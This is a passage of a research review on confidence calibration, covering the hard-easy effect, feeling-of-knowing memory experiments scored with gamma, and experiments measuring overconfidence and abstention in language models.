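Griffin and Tversky (1992) pointed out that the random pairs were also much easier, so the hard-easy effect could account for the difference. Gigerenzer and colleagues had tried to control for difficulty by picking 50 pairs of cities on which the students did as badly as on the general-knowledge questions. These pairs produced the same overconfidence, which shows that the topic wasn't responsible. But because the pairs were chosen for how badly people did on them, they were both hard and selected, so they can't show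 whether difficulty or selection caused the overconfidence.

Griffin and Tversky also asked people to compare American states by population, voting rate and level of education. Accuracy was 68%, 51% and 49% respectively, and people were overconfident. Sieck (2007) takes their work to show that question selection doesn't fully explain overconfidence.

By 1998 there were enough experiments to compare selected and random questions at equal difficulty. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, collected 95 results from selected two-choice questions and 35 from random two-choice questions. Average confidence was 73% for both. Accuracy was 64% on the selected questions and 72% on the random ones, so people were overconfident by 9 points and 1 point respectively.

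They then matched the random sets with accuracy below 70% to selected sets with the same accuracy, so both groups averaged 65% correct. Overconfidence was 10 points on the selected questions and 5 points on the random ones. Selection therefore matters even when difficulty is equal, but about half of the overconfidence on these hard tests appeared without selection. The exact split is uncertain because the comparison is between separate studies with different participants and topics. Benchmarks that keep only questions some model has failed are also selected tests.

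### The ends of the scale and accuracy counted twice

Juslin and colleagues also argue that the usual way of measuring the hard-easy effect exaggerates it, even on randomly selected questions. One reason is that stated confidence on a two-choice question can't go below 50% or above 100%. If people get every answer right, any error in their stated confidence counts as underconfidence, and if they get only half right, any error counts as overconfidence. From almost 40,000 responses collected in their own laboratory, they estimated that stated confidence contains random error with a standard deviation of about 14 points. That error alone would produce 6 points of overconfidence on a test where people get 50% right and 6 points of underconfidence on one where they get 100% right.

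This accounts for only part of the overconfidence on selected questions. Average accuracy on these questions was 64%, at which the same estimate gives about 3 points of overconfidence, but the observed figure was 9.

The second problem is that researchers plot overconfidence, which is confidence minus accuracy, against accuracy itself. Luck in the accuracy figure therefore shifts both axes, in opposite directions. Suppose everyone has a 75% chance on every question and always states 75%. On a test of 50 questions, luck typically moves a score by about 6 percentage points. People who get 81% right will look 6 points underconfident, and people who get 69% right will look 6 points overconfident. The graph will show a hard-easy effect even though everyone judged their chances correctly.

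Klayman, Soll and colleagues (1999) split the questions into two sets, using one to measure accuracy and the other to measure overconfidence. Luck in the first set doesn't carry over to the second, so it can no longer create the hard-easy effect.

Juslin and colleagues applied both corrections to 17 sets of random questions from their own laboratory. The slope in this table is the change in overconfidence for each one-point rise in accuracy, so zero would mean no hard-easy effect:

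| Data | Slope |
|---|---|
| All 95 selected sets | −0.72 |
| All 35 random sets | −0.53 |
| The laboratory's 17 random sets | −0.63 |
| The 17 sets, corrected for the ends of the scale | −0.41 |
| The 17 sets, corrected for counting accuracy twice | −0.42 |
| The 17 sets, with both corrections | −0.20 |

Either correction alone removes about a third of the effect, and together they remove about two thirds. The remaining effect isn't statistically significant, but its 95% confidence interval, from −0.47 to +0.07, includes both no effect and an effect three quarters of the original size. Juslin and colleagues warn that errors can build up when the corrections are combined. They also corrected only random sets, so we don't know how much of the steeper slope on selected questions would remain after correction.

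### What remains after the corrections

Other researchers corrected for chance in different ways. Budescu, Wallsten and Au (1997) estimated the random part of people's confidence and still found overconfidence on hard questions after allowing for it. After their own correction, Klayman, Soll and colleagues no longer found a significant hard-easy effect across eight topics. Confidence and accuracy still differed, but the differences depended more on the topic, the person and how the questions were asked than on difficulty.

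Question format has the largest effect on measured overconfidence. In experiments by Klayman, Soll and colleagues, people were only slightly overconfident on two-choice questions but very overconfident when they had to give a range for an unknown number. The older studies that Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed had found the same problem with ranges. When people gave ranges that should have contained the true value 98% of the time, 20% to 50% of the true values fell outside them. A conclusion about overconfidence from one format may therefore not hold in another, as with the formats that Ghosh and colleagues compared in language models.

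Even a real hard-easy effect reveals little about the mind that produces it. The slope of overconfidence follows directly from the slope of confidence:

slope of overconfidence = slope of confidence − 1

Because confidence is compared with accuracy, the hard-easy effect appears whenever average confidence rises by less than one point for each extra point of accuracy. Noise, trick questions and a habit of giving the same number for every question all cause this. Model A from the earlier example, which always states 60%, would be 20 points overconfident on a test where it got 40% right and 20 points underconfident on one where it got 80% right.

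In *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, Merkle (2009) derives the exact conditions for the effect and concludes that all types of judges show it in almost all cases. Nearly every theory therefore predicts the effect in a new group of people or in a language model, so the size of the slope is more informative than its sign.

### Judging one's rank

Difficulty also affects how well people judge their rank among others. In the Dunning-Kruger effect, the lowest scorers greatly overestimate their rank, while the highest scorers judge theirs more accurately. A common explanation is that unskilled people lack the knowledge to see their own mistakes.

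Burson, Larrick and Klayman (2006) showed, using 12 tasks across three studies, that this pattern depends on how difficult the task is. The best and worst performers were about equally accurate in judging their rank on moderately difficult tasks, but on harder tasks the best performers were less accurate than the worst.

The reversal can occur even if neither group has better insight into its own skill. Suppose that on a task that feels easy, everyone guesses that they are at the 65th percentile, or better than 65% of people. Someone at the 12th percentile is wrong by 53 points and someone at the 88th by 23. On a task that feels hard, everyone guesses the 35th percentile, so the weak performer is wrong by 23 points and the strong one by 53. Burson and colleagues conclude that people at every level of skill make similar errors, and that noise plus a shared bias is enough to explain who looks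 more accurate. The example exaggerates, because real guesses vary somewhat with skill, but it shows how the perceived difficulty of a test can determine which group seems more self-aware.

Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble with Overconfidence*, separate three things that researchers had all called overconfidence. People can overestimate their own performance, overrate themselves relative to others, or be too sure that their beliefs are accurate. The first two often move in opposite directions. On hard tasks, people overestimate how well they did but wrongly believe they did worse than others, and on easy tasks both errors reverse.

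Their explanation is that people know little about their own performance and even less about everyone else's. Suppose people expect everyone, themselves included, to score 5 out of 10 on a quiz, but it is so hard that everyone scores 2. After taking it, they move their estimate of their own score 70% of the way to the truth, to 2.9, but their estimate of other people's scores only 40% of the way, to 3.8. They therefore overestimate their own score by 0.9 points and believe they did 0.9 points worse than others. If the quiz is easy and everyone scores 8, the estimates are 7.1 and 6.2, so people underestimate their own score by 0.9 points and believe they did 0.9 points better than others.

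*Confidence Biases and Learning among Intuitive Bayesians* (Levy-Garboua, Askari and Gazel, 2015) likewise offers one model for both the hard-easy effect and the Dunning-Kruger effect. In this model, people start out unsure of their ability and notice only part of any change in difficulty.

### Comparing groups of different ability

*How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) reports the experiment that shows most directly how a single test can mislead. The experiment compared 12 untrained people, 15 people who had practised stating probabilities with feedback, and 8 experts who studied probability judgment, including Lichtenstein and Fischhoff themselves.

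All three groups answered the same 500 questions about populations, distances and historical dates. In the 1977 work, the researchers called a question hard if many test-takers got it wrong, which inflates the hard-easy effect because the same luck affects both the difficulty label and the measured accuracy. This time they set difficulty beforehand. Each question compared two numbers, such as the populations of two cities, and counted as hard if the larger was less than about 1.84 times the smaller. The groups together got 81% of the easy questions right and 58% of the hard ones.

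Over the whole test, the untrained group was 5.7 points overconfident, the trained group 2.9 points underconfident and the experts 6.8 points underconfident. The trained group also had the best calibration score by a clear margin. But the experts adjusted their confidence best to difficulty. From the hard questions to the easy ones, their confidence rose 0.60 points for each point their accuracy rose, compared with 0.37 for the untrained group and 0.30 for the trained group.

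Lichtenstein and Fischhoff also estimated how hard a test each group would need for its confidence to equal its accuracy. The untrained group would need a test on which it got about 78% right, the trained group 63% and the experts 58%. The trained group got 67% right on the test it took, so it may have been lucky to get one close to that difficulty.

A straight line for each group, drawn from these two sets of figures, reproduces the overall results to within half a point. We can use the lines to estimate each group's overconfidence on other tests:

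| Share the group gets right | Untrained | Trained | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | +11 points | +2 points | −1 point |
| 70% | +5 points | −5 points | −5 points |
| 80% | −1 point | −12 points | −9 points |

The experts are best calibrated in the first row and the untrained group in the last. In the middle row, all three groups are off by the same amount. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff conclude that we can't call one group better calibrated than another without considering difficulty.

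People of different ability who take the same test fall in different rows of this table. Suppose two groups both follow the untrained line exactly, so the same rule connects confidence to accuracy in both groups on any test. If one group gets 60% right and the other 80%, their overconfidence is 11 points and −1 point, and the more able group seems to know itself better. On an easier test, where they get 80% and 95% right, their overconfidence is −1 and −11 points, and the less able group seems to know itself better.

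Lichtenstein and Fischhoff suggest that people don't correct for difficulty because they have no signal of it separate from their own certainty. An easy question is simply one that feels certain. To correct for difficulty, a person would have to think "I'm fairly sure, but this seems like a hard question" and then lower their stated confidence. On easy questions, even apparent guesses contain some knowledge, since people who stated 50% confidence were right about 60% of the time. Someone who abstained on all such questions would lose some right answers.

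The slope also affects abstention. Suppose a model's stated confidence follows the untrained line, so that it matches the model's real chance of being right at 78% and moves only 0.37 points for each point of real chance. If we tell the model to answer only above 70% confidence, it will answer whenever its real chance exceeds 56%. If we raise the threshold to 85%, it will answer only when its real chance exceeds 97%. If a strong and a weak model share this distortion, their effective thresholds shift by the same amount, so the earlier result for equally overconfident models still applies.

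Matching questions on difficulty can make comparisons fairer. Lichtenstein and colleagues paired 73 questions answered by psychology graduate students with 73 answered by their usual volunteers, mostly undergraduates, so that both questions in each pair had the same share of right answers. The graduate students were then only slightly better calibrated. In another test, psychology graduate students got 76% right on both psychology and general knowledge questions, and their calibration did not differ between the two, so expertise in a subject did not improve calibration once accuracy was equal.

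Matching has its own problems. The two groups answer different questions, which may differ in how misleading they are. Choosing questions by their observed scores also selects some that were hard or easy only by luck, and accuracy on those would move back toward the average in a new sample. Juslin and colleagues thought this effect was very small in their own matching because each of their data points was a whole study. It could be larger with a few dozen questions.

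All these comparisons average confidence over right and wrong answers. *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts* separates them, in climate science, psychological statistics and investment. It reports that experts were less overconfident overall than nonexperts and more confident in their right answers. But experts were also at least as confident in their wrong answers, and their resolution was about as low. An expert's remaining mistakes may often be near misses, on which high confidence was reasonable. A score based only on wrong answers could therefore rank nonexperts level with experts or above them, even though experts are less overconfident on average.

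## Human memory experiments that ask about forgotten answers

People who can't recall an answer often feel sure they know it. Psychologists call this the feeling of knowing, and since the 1960s they have tested whether it predicts which forgotten answers a person will later recognise. These experiments are the closest human parallel to the failure-conditioned error rate, because both leave out every question that was answered correctly. They also have the same weakness, because people with good memories fail on fewer, harder questions than people with poor ones.

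### Recall, judgment and recognition

*Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience* (Hart, 1965) introduced the standard procedure. Participants first try to recall the answers to questions such as "Which planet is the largest in our solar system?" For each answer they can't recall, they predict whether they would recognise it. They then take a multiple-choice test on the same questions, with options such as Pluto, Venus, Earth and Jupiter. If the predictions are accurate, people should pick Jupiter more often when they predicted that they would recognise the answer.

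Hart ran two experiments, with 22 and 16 people, and concluded that the feeling of knowing was a fairly accurate guide to what people had stored in memory. Other researchers repeated the procedure with children, older adults and geography students, and with material ranging from nonsense syllables to the names of entertainers. Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984) review this work in *Accuracy of Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments for Predicting Perceptual Identification and Relearning* and describe the typical result as reliably better than chance but far from perfect.

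### Scoring the feeling with gamma

The usual score is the Goodman-Kruskal gamma correlation, which the psychologist Thomas Nelson recommended in 1984. It pairs each answer the person recognised with each one they didn't. A pair agrees with the feeling of knowing if the feeling was stronger for the recognised answer, disagrees if it was weaker, and is left out if the feeling was equally strong for both.

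gamma = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / (agreeing pairs + disagreeing pairs)

Suppose someone fails to recall five answers, ranks them by feeling of knowing and then takes the multiple-choice test. The third column, also invented, gives the share of other people who can recall each answer.

| Question | Rank by feeling of knowing | Other people who recall it | Recognised? |
|---|---|---|---|
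| Capital of Chile | 1 (strongest) | 50% | Yes |
| Capital of Delaware | 2 | 25% | No |
| Tarzan's girlfriend | 3 | 60% | Yes |
| Socrates' most famous student | 4 | 20% | Yes |
| Capital of Australia | 5 (weakest) | 15% | No |

Pairing each of the three recognised answers with each of the two unrecognised ones gives six pairs. The person's feeling ranked four pairs correctly and two incorrectly, because it placed Delaware above both Tarzan and Socrates. Gamma is (4 − 2) / 6, or 0.33. If we score the other people's results in the third column as predictions, they rank five pairs correctly and one incorrectly, for a gamma of 0.67. They therefore predict this person's recognition better than the person's own feeling does.

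A gamma of 0 is chance, and a gamma of 1 is a perfect ordering. Adding 1 to gamma and halving the result gives the probability of picking the right answer from a pair by going with the feeling, which is 67% for the person in the table. Without ties, this probability equals the AUROC. Gamma depends only on the order of the judgments, so it measures resolution, not calibration.

Gamma is also very noisy with so few answers. The person may have only guessed that Socrates' student was Plato, and a wrong guess would have doubled gamma to 0.67.

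### Different memories, different failures

Gamma depends on which answers a person has forgotten, as well as on how well they judge their chance of recognising each one. Suppose two people know exactly how likely they are to recognise each forgotten answer. The person with the weaker memory has forgotten 40 answers, with a 90% chance of recognising each of the first 20 and a 30% chance for each of the other 20. The person with the stronger memory recalled the first 20 and forgot only the other 20, with a 60% chance of recognising each of ten of those and a 40% chance for each of the remaining ten.

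If we compare one answer from each of the weaker person's two groups, the feeling is right in 0.9 × 0.7 = 63% of cases and wrong in 0.1 × 0.3 = 3%. Otherwise the person recognises both answers or neither, and the pair doesn't count. Gamma is therefore (63 − 3) / (63 + 3), or 0.91. The same calculation for the stronger person gives (36 − 16) / (36 + 16), or 0.38. Both people judge their own memory perfectly, but the stronger person's forgotten answers are closer together in their chance of being recognised, which makes them harder to rank.

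*A Comparison of Three Predictors of an Individual's Memory Performance* (Nelson, Leonesio and colleagues, 1986) shows how much gamma depends on the range of feelings being compared. The average gamma was 0.28 across all forgotten answers, but 0.77 when they compared only the two answers for which each person had the strongest and weakest feelings of knowing.

The software kept asking questions until each person had missed a set number, such as 12, so that nobody's score rested on just two or three failures. But someone with a better memory needs more questions to miss 12, and those 12 tend to be harder, so the difficulty mix still differs between people.

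*Episodic and semantic feeling-of-knowing in aging* (Devaluez, Mazancieux and Souchay, 2023) combined 20 experiments on 922 younger and 966 older adults. In most of them, people studied pairs of words and later tried to recall one word when shown the other. On newly learned material, younger adults' gamma was higher by about half a standard deviation. But the younger adults usually remembered more too, and the difference in gamma was no longer significant in a statistical model that set recognition equal in the two groups.

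Experiments designed to equalize younger and older adults' memory have given conflicting results on whether their gammas still differ. One tested younger adults after a week and older adults after two days, which gave them similar recognition scores. Their gammas were also similar, although the younger group did better on word pairs that both groups had seen only once. Another team showed each pair to younger adults for half a second and to older adults for five seconds, and the younger adults still had the higher gamma. When Devaluez and colleagues used data from their own laboratory to compare older adults who had the best recall with younger adults who had the worst, the older group's gamma was still lower. Worse memory therefore seems to explain some of the age difference, but perhaps not all of it.

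There was no clear age difference in gamma on general-knowledge questions, which are closer to the factual tests that language models take. The estimate favoured older adults by 0.10 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.29 in favour of older adults to 0.10 in favour of younger ones. The older groups knew less than the younger ones in some of these studies and more in others, so a difference in knowledge doesn't always produce a visible difference in gamma.

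Both groups' scores also need enough successes and failures to compare. Devaluez and colleagues warn that gamma becomes biased when people recognise nearly everything or almost nothing, or when their feelings are nearly all strong or nearly all weak. In *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging*, Pournaghdali, Cheng and colleagues (2026) add that when people perform near chance, their right answers are mostly luck, so no feeling could predict them and a low score is weak evidence about their self-knowledge.

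### A person's own feeling against item difficulty

In the five-question example, other people's results predicted recognition better than the person's own feeling did. Nelson and colleagues found the same thing in a real experiment with 168 students at the University of Washington. The students answered general-knowledge questions, then ranked the ones they missed by how likely they were to recognise the answer. Each student then took one of four follow-up tests. Two groups took multiple-choice tests, one with four options and the other with eight. A third group studied each correct answer for one second and tried to recall the answers afterwards. For the fourth group, a screen flashed each answer repeatedly, for longer each time, starting at about 27 milliseconds, until the student could read it.

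The researchers compared three ways of predicting which answers a student would get right on the second test. Two used earlier data from other people: the share who could recall each answer, and how strongly those who couldn't recall it felt they would recognise it.

| Predictor | Average gamma | Chance of picking the right answer from a pair |
|---|---|---|
| Share of other people who recall the answer | 0.38 | 69% |
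| The student's own feeling of knowing | 0.28 | 64% |
| Feeling of knowing of others who failed to recall it | 0.12 | 56% |

Nelson and colleagues found that the difficulty of each question for other people predicted a student's performance better than the student did.

If a person rated obscure questions low and famous ones high, gamma would be well above zero even if they had no idea what was in their own memory. A language model could do the same by abstaining whenever a question looks obscure. That would be useful, but it would show knowledge of the questions rather than self-knowledge. A judgment shows self-knowledge only if it predicts something that difficulty doesn't.

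The researchers took pairs of questions of roughly equal difficulty, where the student recognised one answer and missed the other. On these pairs, the student's feeling predicted which answer they recognised with a gamma of 0.34, while the small remaining differences in difficulty had a gamma of 0.08, which was not significantly different from zero. The students therefore had private information about their memories. Difficulty also added information that the feelings lacked, because when a student's feeling was tied between two questions, difficulty still predicted which answer they would recognise, with a gamma of 0.28.

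Oddly, people with private information did worse than a table of averages, and random error in the rankings doesn't seem to explain why. When the researchers repeated some comparisons, students gave the same answer 83% of the time, and nearly all the inconsistency was between questions that were tied or adjacent in the ranking. Difficulty remained the better predictor even for questions further apart.

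The students may have made too little use of difficulty. Their feelings correlated only 0.19 with difficulty, but 0.41 with the feelings of other people who had failed to recall the same answers. Nelson and colleagues suggest that people might do better if they took difficulty into account, but it isn't clear that they could. In an experiment by Nickerson, Baddeley and Freeman, students estimated how many people would know the answers to questions they had failed to answer themselves. Their estimates rose by only 0.24 percentage points for each percentage point increase in the true figure. The fitted line gives an estimate of 31% for a question that 10% of people could answer, and 48% for one that 80% could answer.

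Difficulty's lead was also less general than the averages suggest. It was statistically significant in both multiple-choice groups but not in the other two, and the two predictors were about equally accurate among the students who had restudied the answers. The lead may therefore be partly due to the multiple-choice format, which lets people find an answer by ruling out the others. The students' own feelings were better predictors than other people's feelings in every group except the one that read flashed answers, where the difference was not significant.

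### When misleading questions reverse the feeling

Hart thought the feeling of knowing came from a monitor that checks whether an answer is in memory before the search for it begins. The psychologist Asher Koriat proposed in 1993 that there is no such monitor and that the feeling comes from the search itself. When people search for an answer, fragments come to mind, such as a first letter, a related name or a half-remembered lesson. The more that comes to mind, the stronger the feeling, whether the fragments are right or wrong. The feeling is usually accurate because most of what people remember is right.

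The feeling should therefore fail on questions that bring wrong answers to mind. Koriat (1995), in *Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing*, tested this on 36 psychology students with 95 general-knowledge questions, including many chosen to mislead. The students wrote down an answer if they had one, then estimated their chance of picking the right answer from four options. For each question, Koriat measured how many students gave an answer and what share of those answers were right. When asked for the first Roman emperor (Augustus), fourteen students gave an answer and all were wrong. When asked for Bob Dylan's original surname (Zimmerman), six gave an answer and all were right.

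Students put their chance of recognising the answer at 95% on average after a right answer, 84% after a wrong one and 59% when they left it blank. Their estimates after wrong answers were much closer to those after right answers than to those after blanks.

Koriat then looked only at questions a student had left blank and sorted them by how the other students had answered. Gamma was 0.50 on questions that most of the other students who answered got right. On misleading questions, which most of them got wrong, it was −0.05, no better than chance. When students felt strongly that they knew the answer to a misleading question, they gave themselves a 92% chance of recognising it on average, but they recognised 36% of the answers, where guessing would give 25%.

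In a second experiment, 30 students had five seconds to judge each question, too little time to search their memories properly. The later test gave two options for each question. Koriat chose ordinary and misleading questions that had drawn about the same number of answers in the first experiment, and added a set that brought few answers to mind. He again left out questions that the students had answered.

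| Questions | Average estimated chance | Recognised | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76% | 73% | 0.31 |
| Misleading | 76% | 44% | −0.18 |
| Few answers come to mind | 59% | 45% | 0.02 |

The students felt equally sure about the ordinary and misleading questions but did far worse on the misleading ones. Within the misleading set, feeling surer went with slightly worse recognition, and 24 of the 30 students had a negative gamma. Gamma over all the questions was 0.15, but the same students would have had a higher gamma if fewer of the questions had been misleading.

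We can also calculate a failure-conditioned error rate for people from Koriat's figures. In the first experiment, students attempted about 41% of the ordinary questions in these matched sets and about 40% of the misleading ones. They answered 32% of the ordinary questions correctly and 9% wrongly, so wrong answers made up 13% of their failures. They answered 7% of the misleading questions correctly and 32.5% wrongly, so wrong answers made up 35% of their failures. By this measure, the same students look nearly three times as prone to bluffing on the misleading questions, although they were about equally willing to answer both sets.

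People may be able to tell right fragments from wrong ones to some extent. Koriat's students were more confident after right answers than after wrong ones. He thinks this may be because right answers come to mind more easily. Norman, Blakstad and colleagues (2016), in *The Relationship between Feelings-of-Knowing and Partial Knowledge for General Knowledge Questions*, note that earlier studies disagree on whether the accuracy of fragments affects the feeling of knowing. In their experiment with 26 people, more accurate fragments were associated with better recognition later, so anyone who could judge the accuracy of their fragments could predict recognition better than by relying on how many they recalled.

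### The second test that models seldom take

These experiments can check a feeling of knowing because everyone takes a second test. Without it, a blank answer could mean that the person had never heard of the fact or had it on the tip of the tongue. *Ecological validity of don't remember and don't know* distinguishes two kinds of blank. Younger and older adults answered questions about news events and, when they couldn't, chose "don't remember" or "don't know". On a later multiple-choice test, they got 62% right after "don't remember" and 42% after "don't know". They got 43% right after a wrong answer, so they had about as much hidden knowledge when they said "don't know" as when they answered wrongly.

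Most benchmarks don't test a language model further after it abstains, so they can't separate these cases. The nearest equivalent to the recognition test is a forced-answer run, but the model has to produce the answer, while people taking a recognition test only have to choose it. A model might therefore fail to produce an answer that it could recognize.

A second test is also an imperfect measure of what someone knows. Nelson, Gerler and Narens point out that people can pass a recognition test by guessing or eliminating wrong options, which have little to do with the feeling of knowing. They gave 32 students a multiple-choice test on some of their forgotten answers and flashed the others on a screen. The feeling predicted performance on both tests, with a gamma of 0.29 for recognition and a weaker relationship for the flashed answers. But students whose feelings were more accurate on one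 test weren't reliably more accurate on the other. A person's score for self-knowledge can therefore depend on which second test is used.

The students in that experiment ranked their questions after the researchers told them they had missed every one, whereas a language model has to decide whether to answer before it knows whether it will fail. The failure-conditioned error rate measures the result of that decision. A person could predict very well which forgotten answers they would recognise and still give a wrong answer every time they failed to recall the right one.

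## Controlled experiments on language models

A language model tested in a fresh session has no memory of earlier tests, so researchers can ask it the same question again at a different difficulty, in a different format or without the option to abstain. This avoids some of the problems that human studies must correct for afterwards. The experiments so far suggest that models lower their confidence too little when questions get harder, and that much of what looks like self-knowledge is a sense of which questions are hard for language models in general.

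### Difficulty set from life tables

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions in a preregistered study. They built one of the sets, LifeEval, to vary difficulty while keeping the task the same. A typical item asks how old an American man who has reached 25 will be when he dies, and how certain the model is that its guess is within 5 years of the truth. The person's age and sex vary, and the allowed error is 1, 5, 10 or 20 years.

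US government life tables give the chance that a person of each age and sex dies within the year. From these, the researchers calculate the true probability that a guess is close enough:

true probability = Σ (chance of surviving to age i) × (chance of dying at age i)

The sum covers every age within the allowed error, such as 73 to 83 for a guess of 78 with 5 years allowed. An item's difficulty is 1 minus the true probability for the best possible guess. Difficulty doesn't depend on how any model performed, so luck can't exaggerate the hard-easy effect as it can when researchers count accuracy twice.

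With 1 year allowed, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. With 20 years allowed, their average confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. The same models were overconfident by about 25 percentage points on the hardest items and underconfident by about 12 on the easiest.

The slope in the next table is the rise in overconfidence for each one-point rise in difficulty. A slope of 0 means no hard-easy effect, and a slope of 1 means that confidence doesn't change with difficulty. Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

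| Model | True probability | Confidence | Slope | Slope without suspect responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 5 reasoning models | 54.2% | 53.5% | 0.168 | 0.197 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.4% | 57.2% | 0.053 | 0.053 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 54.5% | 53.1% | 0.180 | 0.177 |
| o3 | 54.2% | 54.1% | 0.189 | 0.412 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.0% | 49.8% | 0.327 | 0.264 |
| Average of 6 chat models | 52.8% | 66.5% | 0.732 | 0.728 |
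| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.8% | 63.6% | 0.192 | 0.238 |
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 59.8% | 0.604 | 0.598 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 53.0% | 79.8% | 0.996 | 0.990 |

The best possible guesses would have had an average true probability of 56.8%, so nearly all the models guessed about equally well. The comparison is unusually clean because the models faced the same mix of difficulty and differed mainly in their confidence. For each extra point of true probability, confidence rose by roughly 0.83 points in the reasoning models and 0.27 in the chat models.

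Some models may have memorised the life tables, which would make their confidence look more sensitive than it is. Another model, acting as a judge, found strong signs of memorisation in 71% of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in half of those from o3. The last column includes only responses with no signs of memorisation, which leaves 45 of 751 for DeepSeek-R1 and 36 for o3, too few to say much about either. Claude Sonnet 3.7 provides better evidence because 692 of its responses remain, and its slope was still less than a third of GPT-4o's.

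LifeEval can't show whether a model recognizes gaps in its knowledge. Its questions are hard because of irreducible chance, since even a perfect forecaster can't predict a stranger's death to within a year. Each question also states the allowed error, which is the main source of difficulty. When a model doesn't know who won a prize, it has to judge from its own memory how likely it is to be right, because the question doesn't state this. A model could do well on LifeEval by being good at arithmetic and still answer confidently about prizes when it doesn't know the winner. The models tested also date from 2025 or earlier.

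### Asking for confidence before the answer

In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology at high-school, college and expert level. The models were overconfident on hard questions and less overconfident, or even underconfident, on easy ones. They also adjusted their confidence less than people had in Moore and Healy's experiments. This comparison is loose because the original human questions weren't available, so the models answered different ones.

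Xu and colleagues call models insensitive to difficulty and Michael and colleagues report a powerful hard-easy effect, but both are describing the same behaviour. As in the human studies, low sensitivity to difficulty produces a strong hard-easy effect. Claude Haiku 3's average confidence on LifeEval stayed near 80% at every difficulty, which was far too high for the hardest items and too low for the easiest.

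Xu and colleagues suspected that producing an answer inflates confidence. Their remedy, answer-free confidence estimation, uses two separate prompts. One shows the model ten questions and asks how many it could answer correctly, without answering them. The other asks only for the answers. The fairest comparison is with a single prompt that asks the model to answer ten questions and then estimate how many it got right. Averaged over the nine combinations of subject and level, expected calibration error fell from 25 to 15 points for Llama 3, from 39 to 14 for Claude 3 and from 18 to 13 for GPT-4o. (The paper's own averages for Claude 3 and GPT-4o appear to be swapped.)

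Most of the gain came from lower confidence overall. Only GPT-4o became clearly more sensitive to difficulty, while the other two models' confidence still varied fairly little with it. Lower confidence improves calibration on hard questions but can worsen it on easy ones. Llama 3 got 90% of college biology questions right, and its calibration error on them was 1.4 points when it gave confidence along with each answer and 17.1 points with the answer-free method.

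GPT-4o's results on open-ended factual questions are more striking. Xu and colleagues drew 100 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and 100 from SimpleQA:

| When GPT-4o gave its confidence | Natural Questions: right / confidence | SimpleQA: right / confidence |
|---|---|---|
| With each answer | 74% / 77% | 31% / 87% |
| After ten answers, as a count | 74% / 78% | 36% / 78% |
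| Before answering, as a count | 74% / 75% | 36% / 25% |

GPT-4o was no less confident on the much harder test than on the easier one when it had just answered the questions. Its confidence fell by 50 points when it had not just answered them, more than its accuracy did.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) offers a possible reason. The models tested were more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's. For one cluster of wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when the answer was presented as the user's and as high as 60% when it was presented as the model's.

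But the answer-free method only estimates a total for ten questions. GPT-4o may have recognized that SimpleQA questions are obscure as a group without knowing which ones it would miss, and to decide when to abstain, a model has to judge each question separately. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models rated the difficulty of individual tasks from a graduate economics exam without solving them. They could identify the hardest tasks, but for the rest, their ratings were only weakly related to whether they succeeded.

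### Question format and abstention

Abstention depends on how a test presents its questions as well as on how hard they are. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three models questions with definite answers, first with the ordinary options and then with "Unknown" added. On true/false logic puzzles, models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time, and accuracy fell by about 20 points. On multiple-choice questions the extra option made little difference. GPT-5.4-nano's results show that difficulty alone can't explain this:

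| Test | Type of question | Right without "Unknown" | Chose "Unknown" when offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLD | True/false logic | 62% | 69% |
| FOLIO | True/false logic | 84% | 22% |
| LogiQA | Four-option logic | 51% | 6% |
| MMLU | Four-option, many subjects | 76% | 2% |
| ARC | Four-option science | 94% | 1% |

The model did much better on FOLIO than on LogiQA but abstained about four times as often on FOLIO. Difficulty still mattered within a format. On FLD, abstention rose with the number of reasoning steps a puzzle required, though it could exceed 20% even on puzzles of one to three steps.

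The option labels had little effect on abstention. It stayed about the same when the researchers relabelled the true/false puzzles as options A, B and C, and changed by at most 6 points when they replaced "Unknown" with an unrelated word such as "Cerulean". One model wrote that it would choose "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty.

Ling and colleagues conclude that models often abstain on questions they can solve. When the researchers removed the "Unknown" option and repeated the puzzles on which models had abstained, the models got about 66% right. But guessing gives 50% on a true/false question, so models would score about 66% if they could solve about a third of these puzzles and guessed on the rest. Many of the abstentions may therefore have been reasonable.

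"Unknown" has a second meaning in these puzzles. FLD and FOLIO originally include conclusions that the given facts neither prove nor disprove, and "Unknown" is the right answer for those. A model that chooses it may be judging that the facts don't settle the conclusion, not admitting ignorance. When the researchers asked models to explain their abstentions, the explanations cited the puzzle rather than the model's own limits at least 94.6% of the time. Ling and colleagues interpret this as models denying an ability they have, but models that had misjudged the logic would give the same explanations. In four-option questions, "Unknown" can't mean that the answer is undetermined, since one option must be right, which may be why models seldom chose it there.

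In *Mind the Confidence Gap*, Chhikara (2025) asked nine models the same factual questions both in open-ended form and as multiple choice with one right and three wrong options. On SimpleQA, Gemma 2 9B abstained on 33% of the open-ended questions and 2% of the multiple-choice ones. Its failure-conditioned error rate, the share of its failures that were wrong answers rather than abstentions, was therefore about 65% on the open-ended questions and 97% on the multiple-choice ones.

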